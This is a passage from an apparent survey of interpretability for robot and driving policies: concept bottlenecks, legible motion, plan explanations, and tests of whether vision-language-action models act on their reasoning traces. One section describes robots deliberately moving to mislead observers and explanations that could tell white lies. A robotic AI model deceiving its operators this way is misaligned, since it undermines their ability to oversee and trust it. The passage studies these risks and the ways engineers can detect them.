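The first term falls as actions that earned more reward than expected become more probable, and the second falls as the concept values approach their labels. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) adds the two terms without a weight, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$.

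Teams of robots were trained to defend a goal in a game of tag. A defender can remove an attacker by facing it at close range and tagging it. The policy predicts five concepts: the direction and distance of each opponent, whether an opponent is in range, the attackers' strategy (left, right or random), and which attacker this defender should pursue. The last concept is an intention, so a person can overwrite concepts to give the robot orders as well as to correct its perception.

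One version of the policy acts on all five concepts and nothing else. Another has three of them, without direction and distance, plus a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that also reaches the action. In the corrected games, a program overwrote every wrong concept at every time step. The defenders won these shares of their games:

| Robots per side | No concepts | Five concepts | Five, corrected | Three and a side channel | Three and a side channel, corrected |
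|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, simulated | 19% | 83% | 84% | 51% | 55% |
| 3, simulated | 16% | 74% | 80% | 55% | 57% |
| 5, simulated | 31% | 78% | 86% | 32% | 40% |
| 2, real | 35% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 0% |

In simulation, the bottleneck improved performance, partly because the designers chose concepts that covered the information a defender needs. The policy without concepts had learned to drive in circles while constantly tagging, which explains why it did no worse on real robots.

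The increase from 25% to 95% is the best evidence in this section that corrections can fix a physical robot's poor performance. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, which made the concept values inaccurate but left the rest of the policy usable. But the comparison covers only 20 games per condition, and the corrections came from a program that had access to a motion-capture system and worked faster than any person could.

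In tests of partial corrections, the real robots won 80% of games when the program corrected only direction and distance, but 60% when it also corrected range and target. Zabounidis and colleagues say the drop occurred partly because the extra corrections made the policy worse at predicting the attackers' strategy. An operator who enters only true values can therefore still harm the outcome by leaving a related value wrong.

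### Objects, relations and unnamed clusters

Many decisions depend on relations between things, such as whether the gripper is left of the knob. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that play Atari video games using two bottlenecks in a row. The first lists the objects on screen with properties like position and size. The second uses fixed formulas to compute distances, speeds and other relations from those properties. A small neural network learns to act on these relations, and the designers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks on all nine games tested.

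The tree for Pong showed that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut worked because the game makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and the ordinary networks dropped to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision most, had marked the ball as relevant for the ordinary networks, so they did not reveal the dependence on the opponent.

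The repair was to delete the opponent from the list of objects. SCoBots trained on the shorter list could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Changing the list and retraining is slower than overwriting a value during play, but it removes the fault permanently, so an operator doesn't have to keep correcting single values.

Near-perfect object positions, read from the game's memory, made the task easier for SCoBots. With simulated detection errors, a version that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned comparable policies on every game but one. A list of objects also has no obvious place for some things that matter. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

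*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) uses no human labels. It sorts the latent states of agents trained to play Go on a 7×7 board into 64 clusters. A new policy then receives only the current position's cluster number, which makes it a strict bottleneck with 64 possible messages. Overriding the cluster number changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. In the remaining trials, the policy's best move was the same for both clusters.

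Pravetz also replaced the moves for one cluster at a time with random legal moves. Doing this to cluster 16, which covers 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing it to cluster 47, the most common at 33%, cut the win rate only to 90.6%. An operator who prioritized concepts by frequency would therefore put cluster 47 ahead of cluster 16, even though cluster 16 affects the win rate more.

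These results establish that the policy depends on the clusters, but the clusters have no names. An operator can't learn anything about the board from the label "Cluster 16" until someone studies the positions in that cluster and finds a description that fits. An agent can also score well with uninformative clusters. One of the agents sorted every position into a single cluster, always chose the same move and still won 98% of its games, apparently because steady play beats this particular opponent on such a small board. In the game Breakout, the same method reduced an agent's reward from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, no better than random play. The right move in Breakout depends on where the ball is heading, and the clusters didn't capture that. A robot arm reaching for a knob also needs this kind of continuous detail.

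### Do the concepts drive Motional's car?

In September 2026, Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a system called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) in *Nature*. The system displays concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist" while the car drives. MIT's announcement, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026), describes it as translating the planner's reasoning into concepts without altering how the car drives. That could fit a display attached to a finished planner. But in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Tomov, a Motional engineer and co-senior author of the *Nature* paper, writes that the final decision-making system "only takes action based on these human-interpretable concepts". By this account, the concepts determine the planner's decision, and its driving ability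 differed from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

The named quantities don't determine everything the car does. In one test, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but the display showed that the experimental planner wasn't basing its decisions on the cyclist, so the safety driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that a separate backup system had braked the car. From the car's behaviour alone, the planner would have looked competent to the driver.

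In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and it stopped again after the researchers removed the cone. According to Tomov, CW-Net revealed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist. The concept described the planner correctly, which helps an engineer looking for the fault, but it would mislead a passenger who took it as a description of the road.

### A danger that is not on the list

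Now put the dishcloth back on the burner, this time under the pan. None of the stove's three concepts covers it. If $x$ is the kitchen with the cloth and $x'$ the same kitchen without it, and the network gives both the same values for knob, pan and hand, then

$$g(x) = g(x') \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(x)) = f(g(x'))$$

With the values from before, the arm turns the knob with a probability of 89% in both kitchens. An operator who checked the entries would find nothing to correct. An operator who saw the cloth through a separate camera could stop the arm by entering a false value, "hand near the burner: 1". This works in the toy example, but in a robot that also backs away from hands or asks people to move, the false entry would trigger those responses too.

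A real network might give slightly different values for the two kitchens because $g$ receives the whole image, so some information about the cloth could reach the action through the number for "hand". This effect, called leakage, would make the entry less trustworthy, and the operator still would not learn about the cloth from it.

Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, notes that a narrow bottleneck may discard information the experts' concepts don't capture. In the tag experiments, when Zabounidis and colleagues trained the policy without the direction and distance concepts or a side channel, its simulated win rate fell from 83% to 23% with two robots per side, and from 74% to 27% with three. The designers could hardly miss that omission, since every game depends on where the opponents are. But if no burner in the training data ever has a cloth on it, leaving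 out the cloth concept would not hurt performance in training or lower test scores.

Adding the concept "cloth on the burner" helps only if the network can detect the cloth. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained a concept bottleneck on robot recordings from LIBERO, the benchmark that includes the stove task, with concepts such as whether a mug is in the microwave. The bottleneck identified the concepts correctly 91.9% of the time on average. Accuracy can overstate how well a network detects rare dangers, because if a cloth lies on the burner in 1% of images, a network that always outputs "no cloth" is 99% accurate.

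One reply to an incomplete list is to let unlabelled information through. A side channel adds a term $r$ to the stove's score:

$$P(\text{turn}) = \sigma(3k + p - 6h - 1 + r)$$

If the cloth makes $r$ equal to −5, the chance of turning falls to 5% and the kitchen is safe, although no entry on the list explains why the arm is waiting. But if $r$ is +5 on the day of the hidden hand, the chance of turning is still 84% after the operator sets $h$ to 1 as before. Koh and colleagues had already noted that the side channel may contain its own version of a concept, so nobody can cleanly correct that concept alone.

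Zabounidis and colleagues tried to separate the side channel from the concepts by removing correlations between them. This removes only linear relationships, and they often had to apply it partially to keep training stable. In simulation with two robots per team, the side channel raised the three-concept policy's win rate from 23% to 51%, though results varied widely between training runs. On the real robots, that policy won two of 20 games without corrections to its three concepts and none with them. Direction and distance mattered most there, but the policy had no concepts for them, so the program had no values to overwrite.

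Another reply is to have a language model propose the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an existing method in which a language model writes the list, a filter shortens it, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches a picture, replaces human labels. A language model asked what can go wrong at a stove might well suggest dishcloths, along with pan handles and spilled oil. But with this method there is no assurance that a person has checked what each number responds to. The labels are only as reliable as CLIP's scores, which may not reflect what is in a given picture. For example, the number labeled "cloth on the burner" might respond to any cloth in the kitchen.

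Even a correct entry may have no effect on the arm. Suppose engineers train the last stage on true concept values, and the cloth entry is zero in every example. In a weighted sum like the stove's, each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the cloth's weight stays at its starting value. If that value is zero, the display can show "cloth on the burner: 1" while the arm turns the knob. For the entry to affect the arm, someone has to set the weight by hand or train the robot on examples with a cloth on the burner.

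## Legible motion and legible plans

A person near the stove can watch a robot's arm and guess where it is going, whether or not the numbers inside the robot have names. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) mathematically defines two properties that help with such guesses. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict, as they do in handwriting: people write clearly for others but scrawl in their diaries, so a friend would expect a diary to be scrawled even though that makes it harder to read.

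Neither definition mentions how the robot chose its movement. Legibility depends on what someone infers from behaviour, so a robot can be legible even if nobody can read its latent state. A bottleneck, by contrast, makes part of the computation readable. A reasoning trace may have no effect on what the arm does, whereas in legible motion the movement itself is the signal. But legible motion conveys little more than the goal, and only once the arm is moving.

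### An arm between a knob and a bowl

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect a robot to be efficient. A cost $C[\xi]$ measures how inefficient a trajectory $\xi$ is, for example by its length, and the cheapest trajectory to a goal is the most predictable one. After the arm has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the model estimates the probability that an observer would give to each possible goal $G$:

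$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\big(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}\,P(G)$$

Here $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest cost of getting from $Q$ to the goal, $P(G)$ is the goal's probability before the arm moves, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching the goal via the movement so far with the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. The bowl becomes less probable if the movement would be a detour on the way to it.

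The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ makes early moments count more. One choice is $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement.

Suppose the knob and the bowl are both 40 cm in front of the gripper, the knob 10 cm to the right and the bowl 10 cm to the left. The arm is reaching for the knob, both goals start out equally probable, and each 5 cm of travel has a cost of one unit. Halfway along the straight path, the knob is 20.6 cm away and the bowl 25 cm. The other terms in the formula are the same for both goals, so the odds on the knob are $\exp((25 - 20.6)/5)$, or about 2.4 to 1. If the arm instead swings out to 15 cm right of the centre line at the same forward distance, the knob is still 20.6 cm away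 but the bowl is 32 cm away, and the odds rise to almost 10 to 1.

| Distance forward | Sideways position on the curve | Probability of the knob, straight path | Probability of the knob, curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0 cm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cm | 12 cm right | 58% | 81% |
| 20 cm | 15 cm right | 71% | 91% |
| 30 cm | 12.5 cm right | 88% | 95% |

If the arm moves forward at a steady speed, these four points give a legibility score of about 0.60 for the straight path and 0.72 for the curve. The curve is at least 5 cm longer, which makes it less predictable.

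Dragan and Srinivasa's method finds such curves by starting from the efficient path and adjusting it repeatedly to raise the score. Exaggeration doesn't help when three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one. Leaning either way would suggest a neighbour, so the direct path is also the most legible. In a scene with an obstacle, the method moved the path closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer. At a stove, this could mean passing closer to a pan handle.

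### What observers inferred

To test the two properties, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two nearby objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored higher the sooner they gave it.

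The legible paths had a mean score of 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The predictable paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points on average. Both effects were small, with the type of path explaining about 2% of the variation. For HERB, the path designed to be predictable didn't match expectations any better than the legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. A robot that plans with a single cost function will therefore misjudge what some of its observers infer.

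The formula also fails when the exaggeration goes too far, because a wider swing can keep raising the score while a real observer may start to think the robot is broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the cost to $C[\xi] \le \beta$ and tested seven limits on 297 people. Legibility peaked at $\beta = 40$, and larger limits up to 320 did not improve it. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Those shown the version with the largest limit were less confident about the goal than those shown the version with $\beta = 40$, and more inclined to believe the robot was going for neither object.

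People can also work better with a robot when they can better guess what it is doing. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and raised their trust and comfort.

### Repairing the observer's model of a plan

A person can follow every movement a robot makes and still not understand why it takes a particular step. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. To a person who doesn't know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step.

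In this account, the robot plans with a model $\mathcal{M}^R$, which lists the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. The person judges the plan by a different model, $\mathcal{M}^H$. A plan $\pi$ costs $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ in a model $\mathcal{M}$, and the best plan in that model costs $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$. The robot's best plan looks strange to the person when it isn't also the best plan in $\mathcal{M}^H$.

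Explicable planning changes the plan. The robot looks for one that works in its own model and is close to the best in the person's:

$$C(\pi, \mathcal{M}^H) \approx C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}$$

Model reconciliation keeps the robot's best plan $\pi^*$ and corrects the person's model instead. The explanation is a set of edits that turns $\mathcal{M}^H$ into a new model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$ in which the plan is the best one:

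$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The algorithm starts from the person's model, changes one fact at a time and searches for the smallest set of changes under which the robot's plan makes sense. For Fetch, the person only needs to learn that driving requires a tucked arm. The person also doesn't know about the torso, but the explanation can omit this because the plan makes sense without it. The method assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can work out the best plan as well as a computer can.

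In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a mock search-and-rescue robot. The robot's map differed from its supervisor's because rubble had blocked some routes and opened others. First, 22 people explained routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's map. Most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps, but people who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest set of differences that was sufficient, as the algorithm does. Another 27 people then played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly.

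The experiment also measured how much avoiding explanations raised the cost of the robot's plans. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 map corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. People still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time, since working out the best route on a map is hard. The experiment contained no impossible plans for the supervisors to catch.

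Explanations of the same length aren't equally useful. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people place different values on edits that are equivalent in theory. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person guides the explanation by asking questions. A question like "why not move the pan first?" becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem, and the person can compare the resulting plan with the original. An operator can therefore test an alternative before the robot moves.

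### Symbols as a shared language

Fetch's planner already works with facts that people can read, such as "arm tucked", but a neural network has no list of such facts. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) propose that it should still communicate in symbols that people know, whatever representations it uses internally. They argue that people would otherwise have to learn the machine's internal representations, or exchange raw material like videos and movement recordings, which takes too much mental effort for complex tasks.

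In one system, users supply a list of concepts, with examples of situations where each does and doesn't apply, and the system trains a classifier to detect each concept. When a user asks why the robot chose its plan over the one they expected, the system runs many samples through the robot's opaque model and uses the results to build a small symbolic model. For a robot working at a stove, the system might find that turning the knob fails whenever "pan handle in front of knob" is true, and give this as the reason for moving the pan first.

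The arm's decision depends entirely on the robot's internal model, which the symbols only approximate, whereas a concept bottleneck would make the decision depend on the entry for the pan handle. The classifiers can also be wrong, so the system attaches a level of uncertainty to each part of its explanation.

If no explanation fits, the system can infer that its vocabulary lacks a concept and ask the user for more concepts. That would help with the dishcloth on the burner only if the cloth had affected the plan and somebody had asked about it.

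### Policies written as programs

People can read a robot's decisions more directly if the policy is a program, like the one Claude wrote for the robot dog in Project Fetch. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain et al., 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes programs for a robot arm and a person corrects them in ordinary language. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, must put each multi-step operation into a named function, so the main program reads as a short list of actions.

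One correction to the robot was to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and only then let go. The model turned this into a reusable skill that lowers the gripper by up to 25 cm, stops when the contact force reaches about 5 newtons, and then opens the gripper. A supervisor can inspect and change the order of these steps, the distance and the force. The skill also includes notes on when to use it and what to watch for. The skill goes into a library that the model reads before writing its next program, so the correction carries over to other tasks.

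On eight tasks with a real arm, ARCHITECT's programs succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with 36% for the VLA π0.5. The programs did better at closing a drawer (90% against 0%) but worse at putting a block in a basket (70% against 100%). The comparison also includes the effect of human help, because an expert had corrected ARCHITECT in up to five practice runs per task. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, ARCHITECT's average fell to 38%.

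As with the robot dog, much of the behaviour comes from routines whose inner workings aren't visible in the code. To pick up a banana, the program passes the word "banana" to one neural network that outlines the object and another that proposes grasps, and gets back the highest-scoring position. Bad grasps were the most common failure. A separate planner works out the arm's path, and the program often checks whether it succeeded by sending a camera image and a yes-or-no question to another model, GPT-5.4. Someone reading the code can see that the arm will try again after a "no", but can't tell whether the "no" was right.

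Chen and colleagues also ran a study in which six people watched the robot fail and described what it should do differently. With an empty skill library, none of the robot's attempts at a second task succeeded without further corrections. With the skills from the first task, four of the six attempts did. The participants based their corrections on watching the arm, so the results show that ordinary language can change a program, but not that people can spot a dangerous line by reading the program.

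### Using the same model to mislead

A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer can also use the calculation to deceive. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, did this by reversing the aim of legible motion, so that the robot makes its actual goal look as improbable as possible:

$$\min_{\xi} \int P(G_{\text{actual}} \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, dt$$

In the stove example, the arm would swing left towards the bowl and turn to the knob only near the end.

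Twelve people played a game in which they had to work out which of two bottles a robot arm was reaching for and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the arm misled them. Their trust in the robot fell, but only seven thought the deception was intentional. Three of the others attributed the strange movement to the arm's mechanics, such as a need to stretch. An operator who explains a misleading movement this way has no reason to report it.

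Explanations of plans carry the same risk. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) notes that model reconciliation would let a robot tell white lies by moving a person's model towards something other than the robot's own. The 2017 algorithm prevents this by requiring every edit to agree with the robot's model. Without that requirement, the search could return a false explanation whenever it was shorter than the true one.

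One reply is that the calculation also helps prevent deception. Efficient motion can mislead people by accident, as when the bowl is directly in front of the knob. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot able to deceive through motion can also measure and avoid accidental deception. An engineer could use the same measure to reject any path on which the true goal looks too unlikely for too long.

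Observers also learn from being deceived, but this gives them limited protection. In a test with 51 people and six rounds, a robot that exaggerated its movements towards the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round and far fewer people by the last. A robot that mixed honest and deceptive movements fooled more people overall, because the honest rounds kept them trusting the robot.

A rule that explanations must be true protects better if someone other than the robot can enforce it. For a planner like Fetch's, an engineer can compare each edit with the written list of facts the robot plans with. A neural network has no such list, and a symbolic model learned from samples of the network's behaviour may contain errors.

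## Tests of whether robots act on their stated reasoning

An engineer can still test a neural network's reasoning trace by changing it and checking whether the robot acts differently. Such tests provide evidence about the first of the five premises, that the action depends on the text.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Engineers mostly judge written reasoning by whether the robot performs better with it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* calls reasoning that passes this test functional, but notes that functional reasoning may not be faithful. For example, learning to write about knobs might make a network better at recognising them, and the arm could then turn knobs more reliably without using the text.

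The paper defines faithfulness through an intervention. Suppose a policy receives an observation $o$, writes a trace in steps $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and then outputs an action $a$. If someone overwrites step $z_k$ with $z'_k$, a faithful policy must satisfy

$$P\big(a \mid z_k \leftarrow z'_k;\; z_1, \dots, z_{k-1};\; o\big) = \sum_{z_K} P(a \mid z_K)\, P(z_K \mid z'_k)$$

The arrow means that someone set the step from outside. The policy then generates the remaining steps from the new one, and the sum averages over the possible final steps. On the right-hand side, the action depends only on the final step. If an engineer changes a car's stated decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the camera image favoured staying in the lane. At the stove, changing "turn the knob" to "open the drawer" must send the arm to the drawer.

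Only a strict bottleneck, in which the image has no direct route to the action, can meet the literal definition. A VLA that uses its camera to find the knob automatically fails. Experiments on VLAs therefore use a weaker test, which measures whether the action changes in the direction of the new text and by how much.

Overwriting steps takes a lot of work, so it is tempting to check only whether the text and the action agree. The paper formalises this check for driving, where a trace has a description of the scene, a justification and a decision. It compares five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. Each pair $(u, v)$ gets $R(u,v) = 1$ if its two parts fit together and 0 if they don't, and the trace's score is the product

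$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

so a single mismatch makes the whole score zero.

The paper proves that a faithful policy always scores 1, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness. If a car's trace contains "slow down" and the car speeds up, the action can't have come from those words in their ordinary sense. The proof assumes that each step makes sense given the one before, so it doesn't cover a policy that uses its words as a private code. A score of 1 doesn't prove faithfulness, because a policy that ignores its text can still write sentences that fit what it does.

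### Exchanging the names of objects

Trinh and colleagues overwrote text in DeepThinkVLA, the policy from the stove example, on LIBERO-Goal, the group of ten simulated tasks that includes the stove. A program replaced each object name with another from a fixed list of 29 and left the other words alone, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". The program could edit the instruction, the trace or both. A run always counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

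| Instruction | Trace | Success, all ten tasks | Success, "turn on the stove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% | 100% |
| Correct | Objects exchanged | 76.5% | 60% |
| Objects exchanged | The policy's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| Objects exchanged | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% | 90% |

Each row covers 600 runs. The last two rows use the same wrong instructions and starting positions, and differ only in the trace. To get a correct trace, Trinh and colleagues ran the policy separately on the correct instruction and the current image, kept the text and discarded the movements. They then gave the arm this text with the wrong instruction, so the correct instruction could affect the movements only through the trace.

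The correct trace raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.7 to 63.8. All ten tasks improved, and the chance of that would be 1 in 1,024 if the trace made no difference. Trinh and colleagues had committed to this comparison before running it. The result is strong evidence that this policy's movements depend on its text, at least when the instruction is wrong.

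The robot's actions depended less on the reasoning trace than predicted. A correct trace was expected to bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. Either the wrong instruction influences the policy independently of the trace, or the conflict between the two disrupts the policy. The benefit of a correct trace also varied widely between tasks. Success at placing a wine bottle on the rack rose only from 0% to 10%.

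Replacing the trace both removes a wrong text and supplies a correct one. Trinh and colleagues did not run the wrong instruction with an empty trace, which would have separated these effects. With no trace, the arm might have inferred from the words "turn on" that the target was the stove, since nothing else on the table turns on. The replacement traces also entered the policy inside an extra pair of markers, which contain nothing about the goal but may have changed the size of the effects. In the one situation the team checked, re-entering the policy's own trace this way changed the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest movement component.

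With a correct instruction, a wrong trace lowered success by 20.8 points. Trinh and colleagues watched five of these runs on the stove task. When the trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, the arm turned on the stove anyway. In the other two runs, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm moved toward it. One of those traces ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." Five runs of one task can only suggest a pattern. If the pattern holds, the 20.8-point drop understates the effect of naming a wrong object that is in the scene, because most names on the list belong to other scenes.

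The same edit had less effect in LIBERO's other three groups of tasks. In an earlier, slightly different software setup, it lowered success by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal, but by 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points in the others. In one of those groups, eight of the nine scenes have only one task each, so the image is enough to identify the task. In another, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and language only specifies which of two identical bowls to move. We would expect these smaller effects from the information measure $I(A;Z \mid O)$, since the text adds little when the observation already determines what to do.

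### Replacing true claims with false ones or nonsense

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same policy in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and got what looks like the opposite result. They used LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered textures, altered lighting and extra objects. They reversed one type of claim in the reasoning trace at a time, for instance changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release". They also tried a fully correct trace, a nonsensical one and none at all. They ran every version on the same 100 episodes, always with the correct instruction.

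| Trace | Success | Change in points (95% interval) | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | – | – |
| Correct | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) | 19.1% |
| False about what the gripper holds | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) | 26.7% |
| False about which object it is | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) | 25.8% |
| False about positions | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) | 24.2% |
| Wrong action | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.8% |
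| Nonsense | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 18.6% |

No change in success was statistically significant. An arm did no better with a correct trace than with nonsense, and it did as well with a trace that called for the wrong action as with no trace. The edits changed the movements, as the last column shows, but not to match the edited words. Reversing "grasp" and "release" changed fewer gripper commands than nonsense did. None of the edits detectably changed how closely the gripper approached its target.

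Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the intentions in the policy's own, unedited traces. About 81% of traces contained an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten movements, the fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of those cases, moved in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in 76.1%.

The 76.1% figure probably makes the policy look worse than it is. A robot can plan to grasp a bowl long before its gripper reaches the bowl, and keep its fingers still until then. The count also relied on keywords, so it may include traces about an object the robot was already grasping. Movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain. When a trace called for a release, the fingers closed 23.7% of the time and opened 8.7% of the time, so when they did move, an operator relying on the trace would have been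 wrong about the direction more often than right.

In the same study, a steering method called TRUST made the traces more accurate during normal operation, but overall success stayed at about 78%.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Karnik and colleagues never gave the robot a wrong instruction, so the second study has no counterpart to the 47.8-point gain. Their policy could always get the goal from the instruction, even when its trace was nonsense. In the first study's last condition, only the trace still named the right object. A policy that takes its goal from whichever text supplies it could produce both results.

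The only condition both studies tested was a correct instruction with a trace that names the wrong object. Success fell by 20.8 points in Trinh and colleagues' study and rose by a point in Karnik and colleagues'. Much of this difference may come from the choice of tasks. Trinh and colleagues measured their drop in LIBERO-Goal, while Karnik and colleagues' full set of 1,509 episodes is spread almost evenly over all four task groups. If the latter's 100 test episodes have the same mix, the average drop expected from Trinh and colleagues' figures is about 8 points. That is much closer to Karnik and colleagues' result, but still outside its interval, which extends down to a drop of 5 points.

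A small disagreement therefore remains, possibly for several reasons. The scenes in LIBERO-Plus look different. Karnik and colleagues changed a trace only when it contained a claim of the type they were reversing, while the first study exchanged every object name in every trace. The second study also used 100 episodes, which is too few to rule out effects of several points in either direction. It shows that the text has no large average effect on success when the instruction is correct, but it doesn't show that the policy ignores the text.

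The effect of an edit also depends on the type of claim it changes. Before their main experiment, Trinh and colleagues tried six other edits, including shuffled sentences, reversed direction words and random text, and all did less damage than exchanging object names. Karnik and colleagues say an earlier version of that work found the policy insensitive to spatial terms and to whether the text was coherent. The most plausible reading of both studies is that DeepThinkVLA gets some information about its target from the trace and infers most of the rest, including when to open and close the gripper, from the image.

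That would make the trace useful to an operator for only some corrections. If the robot has misunderstood the instruction and is about to open a drawer, replacing "drawer" with "stove" in the trace has a fair chance of redirecting it. Rewriting "grasp" as "release" probably won't help when the robot has understood the instruction but is gripping too early. The operator also can't rely on the trace to cancel a correct instruction, because the arm still turned on the stove in 60% of runs where the trace named something else. Neither team reports testing a plain order to stop.

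### Driving models whose text matches the path

Driving provides the clearest examples of text that agrees with the action without guiding it. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied ORION, a model that answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the right decision before it plans a path. They ran it in CARLA, the driving simulator that produced its training data. As it approached pedestrians, stopped cars, traffic lights and stop signs, its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its planned action 74% to 100% of the time. On agreement alone, it was the best of the three models they tested.

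Nguyen and colleagues then took a trace that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. At 81.9% of steps, the car planned to cover less distance over the next three seconds, by 0.44 metres on average. The trace's meaning does not seem to explain this, because when they shuffled its words into a random order, the distance still fell at 81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres. When they replaced the whole trace with the word "depicts" repeated, it fell at 90.4% of steps, by 0.85 metres. Of the traces they wrote by hand, only the one that called for acceleration made the car brake more than usual.

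A shuffled copy had the same effect as the original, so ORION's text affects its driving, but not through what the sentences mean. A test that only replaces a trace and looks for a change would miss this, which is why the control conditions matter as much as the edit. Nguyen and colleagues also re-entered each model's own trace by the same route and found no change in the planned path, so the insertion itself wasn't causing the braking.

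Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, built a control for wording into their measure. They edited the traces of four driving models and compared each new path with the path from the unedited trace. Then they subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

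Here $d_T$ is the average distance between the two paths after edit $T$. If a model reacts to any new wording, both terms rise and the difference stays near zero. For scale, Manalu and colleagues measured how far each model's path moved when they blanked its camera images. The next table gives $\Delta_T$ as a percentage of that movement. ORION was tested on different scenes from the other three models.

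| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
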